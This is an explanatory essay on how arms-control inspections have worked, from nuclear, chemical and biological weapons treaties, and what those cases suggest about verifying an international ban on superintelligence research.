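Technologies fall into a "dead zone" for arms control when their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections could expose other military systems. Space technology moved into this group during the 1970s, as satellites took on many more military and commercial tasks. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Reagan administration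 told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections might disclose too much about other American systems.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and is mostly kept separate from other military and industrial work, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states have accepted nuclear inspectors.

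These ratings rest on the researchers' judgement, and most of the evidence for the dead zone comes from five cases. None of the 29 cases was a ban on research. The theory can also explain the same event in more than one way. For example, American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the missiles, which had moved into underground silos and no longer looked like space rockets.

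### Where nanotechnology and AI fall

Vaynman and Volpe did not rate nanotechnology. They left out components, manufacturing methods and technologies that merely improve other weapons, and most nanotechnology falls into these categories. Altmann expected nanotechnology to pervade every area of the military, from uniforms and munitions to computers, which suggests it would rate high on their criterion of integration. It would rate low on distinguishability, because military and civilian researchers use much the same instruments.

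Drexler's molecular assembler is harder to classify because nobody has built one. Early experiments towards building it would resemble ordinary chemistry, so distinguishability would be low. Integration would depend on how a state organised the work. A very large, separate programme of the kind Gubrud expected would resemble the nuclear case, in which inspectors can enter without seeing much else. A small team inside a general defence laboratory would fall in the dead zone.

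Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and armed forces and companies will use AI for a great many tasks. More recent evidence supports them on integration. According to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), nuclear-armed states are rapidly building AI into their nuclear weapons operations. Vaynman and Volpe suggested that states should limit what AI systems do instead of who possesses them, but conceded that a state could then respond to a violation only after it had done its damage. That would do little to reassure people who want to ban artificial superintelligence, since they fear damage that nobody could repair.

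Training the largest AI models is easier to observe than AI in general because it takes thousands of advanced chips in an installation that needs power and cooling. But the same installation may also be used for commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley places such training "uneasily between" fixed missiles and biotechnology.

A treaty can avoid part of the problem by banning civilian uses too. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, which would have spared inspectors from telling military ones from civilian ones but badly harmed the civilian economy. A ban on superintelligence research would apply to companies and armies alike, so inspectors would not need to know whether a project was military or civilian. They would still have to distinguish superintelligence research from AI research that remained legal.

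### Other reasons to refuse

Governments also refuse inspectors for reasons that have little to do with military spying, such as protecting commercial secrets. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. An inspector examining an AI training run could learn how a leading company organises its most valuable process. Confidentiality rules can reduce this risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would make leaks by inspection staff a crime. A government could also compensate a company for a stolen trade secret, but compensation would not fix a weakness in air defences that an enemy had discovered.

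A government may also want to keep the option of cheating. A commentary from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, accuses China of favouring AI arms control because it intends to cheat while Americans obey the rules. If true, this would be a reason to demand strong inspections, since they would hurt a cheat most. A government can also want to cheat later and genuinely fear spies. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes but planned to resume them once other countries lifted their sanctions.

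Some governments fear unequal treatment. The same inspection clause may harm one side more than the other, because a visit reveals more about a secretive state than about one with a free press. During the Cold War, American officials believed their country's openness already put it at a disadvantage, so they favoured inspections, and the Soviet Union resisted them. Inspections can also be openly one-sided. The Allies supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and France later insisted on inspections to keep Germany militarily inferior.

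Finally, a state that is ahead may want to keep its lead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by John Maurer, lists advantage as one of three purposes for which governments negotiate, along with disarmament and stability. The leader may suspect that others want a treaty so they can catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy makes this argument about China and AI.

Coe and Vaynman would reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so wanting a lead does not rule out a treaty. This argument is weaker if the leader expects to win the race. Daley accepts that a large enough lead in AI might give one country a lasting and decisive advantage. A leader that expected such an advantage would have no incentive to join even a modest scheme that only warned each side of the other's large training runs, and better inspection methods would not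 change its mind.

### Telling fear from pretext

Outsiders cannot easily tell why a state refuses inspectors, though the sites it obstructs give some evidence. A government that fears espionage should obstruct visits to places that hold secrets unrelated to the inspection and allow visits elsewhere. Iraq's behaviour fitted this pattern. But its Special Security Office handled both Saddam's safety and the concealment of weapons, so a government that was hiding weapons would have obstructed the same visits.

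A state's counter-offers are better evidence of its motives than its refusal to admit inspectors. A state that only wants to protect unrelated secrets should accept, or even propose, a method that shows whether it is complying and hides everything else, whereas a cheating state has to reject every method that would work. The Soviet Union passed this test when it agreed to inspections in 1987.

Negotiators can check whether a refusal is sincere by asking if the information is still secret. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman points out that satellite images already show where many military bases are and sometimes what is on them, so a government cannot plausibly refuse inspectors to hide a location that anyone can look up. Negotiators can also ask whether they would accept the access they demand from others. American officials could not accept inspection at any time and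 place themselves, which suggested that Soviet fears of it might be genuine.

Internal records provide the best evidence, but they usually become available years too late. The British papers and the Iraqi recordings show officials worrying about exposure in private, when they had no foreign audience to deceive. The Soviet records suggest that one part of a government can mislead another with a pretext, since the generals had given their political leaders a security argument that those leaders came to doubt.

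A demand for more inspection can be a pretext too. Daley warns that a treaty's opponents can cite every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody could verify it, then insist on stricter checks to kill the agreement.

### Filtering what inspectors learn

Supporters of inspection reply that a state can show it is complying without revealing its other secrets, as the missile sensor of the 1980s was meant to do. Nuclear disarmament researchers have worked on information barriers, which remove sensitive data from a measurement before inspectors see the result. They are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which could confirm that two warheads are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would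 see less unrelated activity.

In the illustration above, a filter that halved the loss of secrets would make the second deal worthwhile for the state. At four fifths of full access, the state would then lose secrets worth 8, which is less than the 10 it gains from mutual restraint.

The inspected state also needs to know that the filter works, which Vaynman calls "demonstrable control" in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. The host can fix the direction and resolution of a mounted camera, but a human inspector can look around, and the host cannot find out what the inspector remembers even if it confiscates all the notes. The monitoring state may have to reveal its own secrets to show how advanced equipment works, which gives old and familiar instruments an advantage. Vaynman expected AI to make inspected states more fearful, since they could not tell what a rival might learn by applying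 software to fragments of data that used to be harmless.

Daley argues that under an AI treaty, a series of simple reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, power consumption, hiring and scientific publications to estimate when a new model would be ready. It could also store the data and reanalyse them years later with better software, so the inspected state would have to allow for methods that don't exist yet.

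Better analysis may not help. Suppose it doubles both figures in the illustration's second deal, so that full access detects 50 per cent of cheating and reveals secrets worth 40. Inspectors then need only two fifths of full access, but the state still loses secrets worth 16 and still refuses. Better analysis makes the deal easier only if it increases detection by a larger factor than the loss of secrets.

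Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A state that fears exposure provides less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians and officials on the other side use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of exposure. Daley infers this cycle from nuclear negotiations and applies it to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. He wants treaty designers to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he accepts that this doesn't show the method would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

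Filters work best when inspectors have a narrow question to answer, such as whether a missile belongs to a banned type. To enforce a research ban, inspectors may have to find out what a laboratory's researchers are trying to learn, and in a military laboratory that may be what the state wants to hide. Vaynman accepts that the trade-off has no solution when the same information both proves compliance and exposes a weakness. Inspectors would have a narrower question to answer if the treaty limited something countable, such as the number of chips in a building or the amount of computing in a training run.

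## How have nuclear and chemical inspections worked in practice?

In early 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, American officials first worked out what nuclear inspectors would have to see. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, headed a committee that gave the problem to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the chairman of a federal power agency. The consultants decided that inspections alone could not enforce a ban on nuclear weapons.

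### Ownership in place of inspection

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed that an international body should own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Its first section explains why the group unanimously rejected the simpler scheme it had started with, in which governments would renounce the bomb, keep their nuclear plants and let inspectors check them. Since the same plants could supply power stations or bombs, each government would suspect its rivals and might start a secret programme of its own.

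The consultants also thought that adequate inspection would cause constant friction. A single plant that enriched uranium by gas diffusion would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, many technologists and probably students were working. They would also see industrial secrets, and the consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. The inspectors would need to know as much as the people they inspected, because they could not search intelligently for a process they had never heard of. But few able scientists would want such dreary police work.

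Under the consultants' plan, an Atomic Development Authority would own uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, while nations kept safer activities such as work with medical isotopes. This would make inspectors' work easier, because a government that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever it said the plant was for. The consultants admitted that their plan would speed up the end of the American monopoly, since the United States would eventually have to hand over its knowledge and some of its plants.

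Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as a negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. He also wanted the Authority to have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, so that it would remain the best-informed body in the field. This would have banned every national government from doing such research. Control of uranium would have made the ban easier to enforce, because a team that secretly designed a bomb would have had no material to build it with.

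The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. He refused to give up the veto and objected that Baruch's system would interfere in countries' internal affairs. The order mattered to both sides because Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have scrapped its bombs before anyone could check Soviet laboratories, which were already working on a bomb.

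The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. In June 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspections of nuclear facilities that would stay under national control. Western governments rejected this as inadequate, for much the same reasons the consultants had given. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

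### Three inspections or seven

By the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing much more limited inspections. They wanted to ban nuclear tests, and their instruments could detect most tests from abroad. But seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

In early 1963, as Daley recounts in War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, while the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and Khrushchev's government feared that they would spy. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, rather than on a technical calculation.

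In a made-up example where 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random, they would find a single hidden test 6 per cent of the time with three visits and 14 per cent of the time with seven. This suggests that intelligence about where to look would have mattered more than the extra four visits.

In August 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect them without inspectors. The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, which was harder to verify without inspectors, and the nuclear powers carried out hundreds more of them. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests would permit on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approved, but it has never entered into force.

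### A trial with real and fake bombs

The United States ran an experiment on its own weapons to measure how much inspectors might learn. The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up Project Cloud Gap in 1963 to test whether disarmament measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The project's main test concerned an American offer to dismantle nuclear weapons and move their uranium and plutonium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same.

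The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a test that ran from June to October 1967 at four weapons plants. American military officers played the foreign inspectors and had to distinguish 40 real weapons due for retirement from 32 fakes. The organisers gave them four levels of access, while classification specialists noted every secret that came into view.

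| What the inspectors could use | Classified items exposed | Weapons judged correctly | Fakes spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view, measurements and weight | 34 | 48% | 3% |
| Also a look through access doors and a Geiger counter | 41 | 68% | 40% |
| Also neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 60 | 75% | 53% |
| Also X-ray pictures | 112 | 80% | 62% |

The specialists counted some secrets more than once because inspectors came across them in several places. Without the repeats, inspectors saw 33 items at the lowest level and 60 at the highest. Some leaks were hard to foresee. An inspector could work out the frequency of one weapon's radar fuze by measuring the antenna on its casing, and one team picked up a speck of radioactive material from a work area, analysis of which revealed a secret.

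Each increase in access improved detection, but the number of additional classified items exposed varied widely. The Geiger counter and open doors raised the share of fakes spotted by 37 percentage points and exposed seven more classified items. The X-rays raised that share by only 9 points and exposed 52 more items. These detection rates partly reflect the design of the fakes, since the organisers made most of them detectable at a particular level of access. The inspectors also had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubt, which explains why they caught almost no fakes at the lowest level.

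Some of the secrets were more important than others, which a simple count does not show. Allan Lebowitz reported in *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), an internal U.S. Atomic Energy Commission memorandum, that a portable Geiger counter alone had revealed extremely sensitive design information about some thermonuclear weapons. The step that exposed the fewest secrets in the table may therefore have revealed far more than its count of seven suggests. Reviewers on a second panel correctly judged every weapon when they had information from its complete disassembly, but that information would also have shown them its design.

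The hosts had not tried to hide anything, so the trial probably overstated how many secrets a prepared government would lose. The agency thought that a special building, with masked weapons and blended material, could protect most secrets if inspectors were limited to looking. But the inspectors noticed only 56 per cent of the classified items in front of them, and a hostile government would send people who knew what to look for.

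The organisers also tested cheating in the laboratory. Inspectors checked the purity and composition of uranium and plutonium samples on the hosts' equipment while technicians secretly swapped materials or altered the readings. The technicians tampered with 187 of 504 operations, and the inspectors correctly identified seven of these. Three professional scientists then tried the uranium tests and caught none of the tampering. The agency recommended that inspectors use a laboratory they fully controlled.

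The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* reports that American officials came to think they might never find a secure, verifiable way to dismantle warheads. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff had a simpler objection to the trial. The United States had offered to give up agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium, so it didn't matter whether the dismantled objects were real bombs, as long as they yielded the right amount of material. In the staff's view, the trial had put the country's most closely guarded designs at risk to check something the agreement did not depend on.

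### Missiles that both sides could list

American and Soviet inspectors first entered each other's nuclear missile sites under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It was the first nuclear arms control treaty with on-site inspections (Anderson and McDonald, 2017, *Deter and Downsize*). Both countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

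They exchanged lists of the places where they made, stored, repaired or deployed these missiles, and inspectors could visit only places connected with the lists. After landing, an inspection team had up to 24 hours to name a site, and the host then had nine hours to take it there. Each side could make 20 of these short-notice visits a year at first and fewer later. Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post outside one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

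Negotiators could leave the rest of both countries closed to inspectors because the treaty banned these missiles completely. A single missile found anywhere after the deadline would be a violation, so inspectors did not have to determine whether a country had 300 or 350. The missiles were also large and travelled with launchers and support vehicles, so satellites could watch for them outside the listed sites. The treaty forbade production and flight tests but allowed design work.

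The Votkinsk plant needed a permanent inspection post because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked similar. American inspectors measured the containers that came out and X-rayed part of some of them. Even under this narrow arrangement, the Soviet side sent several missiles through the gate without X-rays in March 1990, during a dispute over how to operate the machine.

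The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by the middle of 1991, and inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a cruise missile that the treaty banned. It had detected the test flights with its own intelligence, but it could no longer send inspectors when Russia denied the charge. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

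Anderson and McDonald argue that experience with inspections made the American and Russian governments more willing to accept them. Under the 2011 New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile while covers hid their shape, a procedure that neither side would probably have accepted during the Cold War. That willingness also depended on politics. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

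### From "anywhere, anytime" to managed access

Inspectors could not look for chemical weapons at a short list of sites, as they could with missile bases, because an ordinary chemical plant or laboratory might make them. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva, known as the "anywhere, anytime" proposal. It required a party to open any military or government-owned site within 24 hours of a request, with no right to refuse. The Soviet Union objected that this would expose almost its whole economy, which the state owned, while sparing private American companies. Critics suspected that the United States had demanded so much because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

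In August 1987, during negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Moscow accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. American military and intelligence agencies now had to consider that foreign inspectors might enter their own secret facilities. Britain had begun rehearsing such inspections at its military sites, and reported that managed access could protect secrets without defeating the inspection's purpose. In July 1991 the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a version that gave hosts more time and included managed access. The final treaty largely follows this approach.

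A state that suspects another of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask it for an explanation, due within ten days, or request a challenge inspection straight away. To request an inspection, it must name the site and give its evidence to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty. The inspection then follows a timetable in the Convention's verification annex.

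| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the host's entry point |
| OPCW's 41-member Executive Council may stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty | 12 hours after it receives the request, by a three-quarters vote |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team reaches the entry point |
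| Host may propose a different boundary for the inspection | 24 hours after the team reaches the entry point |
| Host brings the team to the boundary | 36 hours after the team reaches the entry point |
| Host gives access inside the boundary | 108 hours after the team reaches the entry point |
| Inspectors finish | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

A host can have five days between learning which site will be inspected and letting inspectors in. This is too short to dismantle a production line unnoticed, especially as inspectors can check trucks at the gates. But they may not search people leaving the site or their private cars, so a scientist could leave with notes, a computer drive or a vial. The negotiators designed these rules to catch weapons and production equipment, which are harder to move.

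Inside the site, the host may ask inspectors to choose a random sample of rooms instead of entering all of them. If it keeps them out of a place, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way. It may also take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property, a provision that reflects American concerns about searching private companies without a warrant.

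Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the president may refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security interests. Using this power would put the country in breach of the Convention, and no president has had to decide whether to use it. The Act also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

### The inspection nobody has requested

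No government had asked for a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reported in early 2026 that the procedure had still never been used. States have instead asked the OPCW for less formal missions in countries including Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and Britain.

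The OPCW trains for challenge inspections, but many of its 193 members have not completed the paperwork for them. By May 2025, 51 had not designated the entry points where a team would arrive, and 107 had sent no information about the radio frequencies it could use. Another 20 had given no usable answer about visas. Any of these gaps could delay a team whose deadlines are set in hours.

Syria offered an obvious case for a challenge inspection. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. One was a military research centre at Barzah, in Damascus, which the United States linked to chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors had visited it in November 2017 under a special arrangement for Syria and had seen no activity that broke the Convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical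 Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead of attacking. An inspection might have produced new evidence, but the three governments had already discounted the inspectors' earlier findings at Barzah.

Russia has kept inspectors away without having to refuse a challenge inspection. After the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, Russia invited the OPCW to investigate. The OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, later said the visit had not taken place because Russia set stricter conditions than other countries did, according to TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons*.

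Navalny died in prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said he had been killed with epibatidine, a poison found in a South American frog. Moscow called the accusation absurd and argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not cover epibatidine, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The Convention does not list the poison, but it covers any toxic chemical used to kill.

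On 5 March the same five governments formally requested clarification from Russia. Russia replied eight days later, within the ten-day limit (OPCW, *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026). France sent a further letter on 4 May (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). In November Britain was still pressing Russia through other channels, and in its statement to that month's conference it called on the OPCW to identify those responsible for using toxic chemicals in Ukraine.

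Ukraine had published its own investigation a week earlier, and OPCW staff had confirmed that the investigation's methods met OPCW standards, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

A challenge inspection might not have helped the five governments. Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, told Meduza that chemists had probably made the epibatidine in an ordinary laboratory and could easily have removed the traces before inspectors arrived. Russia could then have pointed to the clean result as proof of innocence. An accuser needs to know which building to name and to expect that evidence will remain there, and both conditions are rarely met when the work is done on a small scale in a laboratory.

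### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq how little they could see when a state chose which buildings to show them. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the 1980s they regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, confirmed that Iraq's declared reactor fuel was still there, and reported no violation. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists in other buildings at the centre were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

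The agency had authority to look for undeclared material but in practice inspected only what Iraq declared. The full programme came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying parts of huge magnets. Iraq had used the magnets to separate uranium isotopes by a method that the United States had developed in the 1940s and then abandoned. The method was in the open literature, unlike the unknown processes that had worried Lilienthal's consultants, but few outsiders had expected anyone to revive it.

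The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. More than 140 states have since brought one into force. These states must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can usually visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and they can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. A speck had revealed a secret in the 1967 trial, and analyzing such particles became a standard way to check compliance.

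The protocol also covers some research. States must declare government-backed research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle even when it uses no nuclear material, but they need not declare theoretical or basic scientific research. While preparing its first declaration in 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. Inspectors had not detected the experiments at the time. They learned of them because the government was willing to comply and had to ask its own laboratories what they had done.

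The United States had no obligation to accept an Additional Protocol because it is a nuclear-armed state, but it brought one into force in 2009. The US protocol excludes any access to activities "with direct national security significance" or to related places and information, and the US government decides what qualifies. States without nuclear weapons may use managed access, but the Model Additional Protocol gives them no such exclusion.

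### The spies among the inspectors

After the 1991 war, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council left the nuclear work mainly to the IAEA and created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to handle the rest. UNSCOM had the right to enter any site without delay, and it supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty.

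UNSCOM had almost no staff or equipment of its own. Governments lent it experts, the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and intelligence agencies suggested where to look. Iraq hid documents and moved equipment before visits. To find out who was organising this, inspectors began intercepting Iraqi radio conversations, which could also help anyone who wanted to kill Saddam.

Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies. In early 1998 it kept them out of eight presidential sites until UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan agreed that diplomats would accompany them there. The Washington Post and other newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used UNSCOM for its own purposes. According to the Post, technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and intercepted Iraqi military communications without telling the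 commission. American officials acknowledged gathering intelligence through UNSCOM but denied doing so to overthrow Saddam.

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, after UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating and the inspectors left. The targets included the security services and guard units that protected Saddam. The public record does not establish how much of the targeting was based on UNSCOM's work. Iraq did not let inspectors back in for almost four years.

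The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but insisted on giving them no information in return. His teams entered Iraq in November 2002 and visited presidential sites without the diplomats who had escorted earlier inspectors. They had found no stockpiles of banned weapons when they withdrew in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

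## What does the ban on biological weapons show about checking research?

Of the existing weapons treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention comes closest to a ban on research, since most of the work it restricts happens in laboratories. It has no inspectors. A weapons team can grow a large stock of germs from a few cells, so it needs no equivalent of a uranium mine or enrichment plant. It mainly needs to know which strain to use and how to keep it alive in the air. The fermenters and freeze dryers it uses also have civilian uses. Lewis (2026) recalls in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early efforts at control.

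Defensive research makes the ban harder to check. To test a vaccine or a gas mask, army scientists need the germ and may have to spray it as a fine mist. A weapons designer would run much the same experiment. Since the convention judges research by its purpose, an inspector would have to decide what the scientists intended.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972, then enlarged its germ weapons programme and continued it for about twenty years. In about 1973 its leaders set up Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines while working for the military. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy head, later estimated that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, and the whole programme, including the army's laboratories, about 60,000. He also wrote that Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan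 could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run.

No other country had a right to check. The Soviet government would not accept inspectors until 1986 and 1987, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Western governments settled for an unverified ban partly because they considered the weapons of little use. President Richard Nixon had already given up the American ones in 1969, when his advisers considered them unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons.

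Western intelligence agencies suspected several Soviet military sites, but satellite pictures could not show what was growing inside them. Their best clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a closed army laboratory. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found that plausible. The argument lasted until 1992, when the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, blamed the army. Meselson then led a team to the city and showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

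Biopreparat's real purpose stayed hidden until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His account surprised Western officials, and their governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private the next year. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and supplied much of the remaining detail. Joy wanted scientists to report violations of a research ban, and here two of them revealed what satellites could not, but the first senior insider came forward some sixteen years after the agency began work. The case also qualifies Gubrud's view that a very large research effort would be hard to hide completely, because Biopreparat had the workforce of a small city and a plausible civilian cover was enough to hide its purpose.

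### The visits of the 1990s

An American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The hosts had cleaned up beforehand and described all the work as defensive or medical research. The visitors saw chambers for testing airborne germs, including one built to withstand explosions, and a scientist at an institute in Siberia accidentally revealed that the staff worked on smallpox. The team went home convinced that the programme was offensive, though their hosts never admitted it. Soviet experts, including Alibek, visited the United States in December. Alibek saw disused buildings and concluded that the Americans had ended their offensive programme. He later wrote that his superiors wanted a report saying it was still running.

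Yeltsin's government admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. According to CISSM, no other superpower has admitted to violating an arms control treaty of the period so completely. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia would open its non-military biological sites at any time, without limits on access. For military sites, the three governments promised only to set up working groups to consider reciprocal visits, during which visitors would have to respect "confidential information".

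Western teams then visited a few civilian sites. British ministers have given Parliament two different counts of these visits. The answer in Hansard (1994) lists five sites and three trips, beginning in November 1992, while a 1999 answer in Hansard lists four sites and two trips, in October 1993 and January 1994. Russian teams visited Western companies in return. One of the sites they visited was a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to fill anthrax bombs. That history gave the Russians grounds to ask their own questions.

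Russia never opened its main military laboratories at Sergiev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk). Russian negotiators wanted matching access to American military sites, including some abroad, and the talks petered out in the mid-1990s. Western officials took the lack of access as a sign that some of the old programme survived, and the State Department still accuses Russia of having an offensive one. Russia could answer that no country shows its military laboratories to a rival without getting similar access in return. The visits settled little because they did not include the military laboratories, where both explanations needed testing.

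### Could inspectors tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant?

While these visits went on, the convention's members asked a group of government scientific experts, known as VEREX, what inspectors could achieve. The group studied the question in 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 possible measures, some on site and some from a distance. It concluded in September 1993 that some would strengthen the convention. Governments have not examined the science of verification thoroughly since then, according to CBW Events, a service that reports on the convention's meetings.

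Several governments also held trial inspections. Canada and the Netherlands held one at a large vaccine factory, Britain held some at pharmaceutical and research sites, and Britain and Brazil ran one together in 1996. The organisers mostly reported that a small team could tell within a few days whether a site's work matched its stated purpose. Inspectors learned more from talking to staff and reading records than from looking at tanks and pipes. The organisers also found that managed access could protect company secrets. But the hosts were volunteers with nothing to hide, so the trials were much better at measuring the burden on an honest laboratory than the chance of catching a dishonest one. Nobody ran a biological version of the 1967 trial in which American officers had to pick out fake bombs.

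After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than any treaty would give them, but they still took four years to establish that the defeated country had run a factory-sized germ weapons programme. Iraq told them that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed, and they found no germ weapons there when they visited from 1991. They learned more by writing to suppliers. Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, vastly more than its hospitals could use, and could not explain where they had gone. In July 1995 it admitted having made germ agents, and in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted having put them into weapons.

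### The draft protocol of 2001

In 1994 the convention's members set up a group to negotiate a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would create an inspection system. By 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Toth of Hungary, had reduced 343 pages of disputed wording to a 218-page compromise.

| Measure | How it would have worked |
|---|---|
| Declarations | Each state lists its biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain work with dangerous germs |
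| Transparency visits | A small team visits declared sites chosen at random, with two weeks' notice, for up to two days; the host decides how much access to give |
| Clarification | States consult about gaps in a declaration, and a visit may follow |
| Investigations | A state that suspects a violation asks for an inspection of a site, or of an unusual outbreak or attack |

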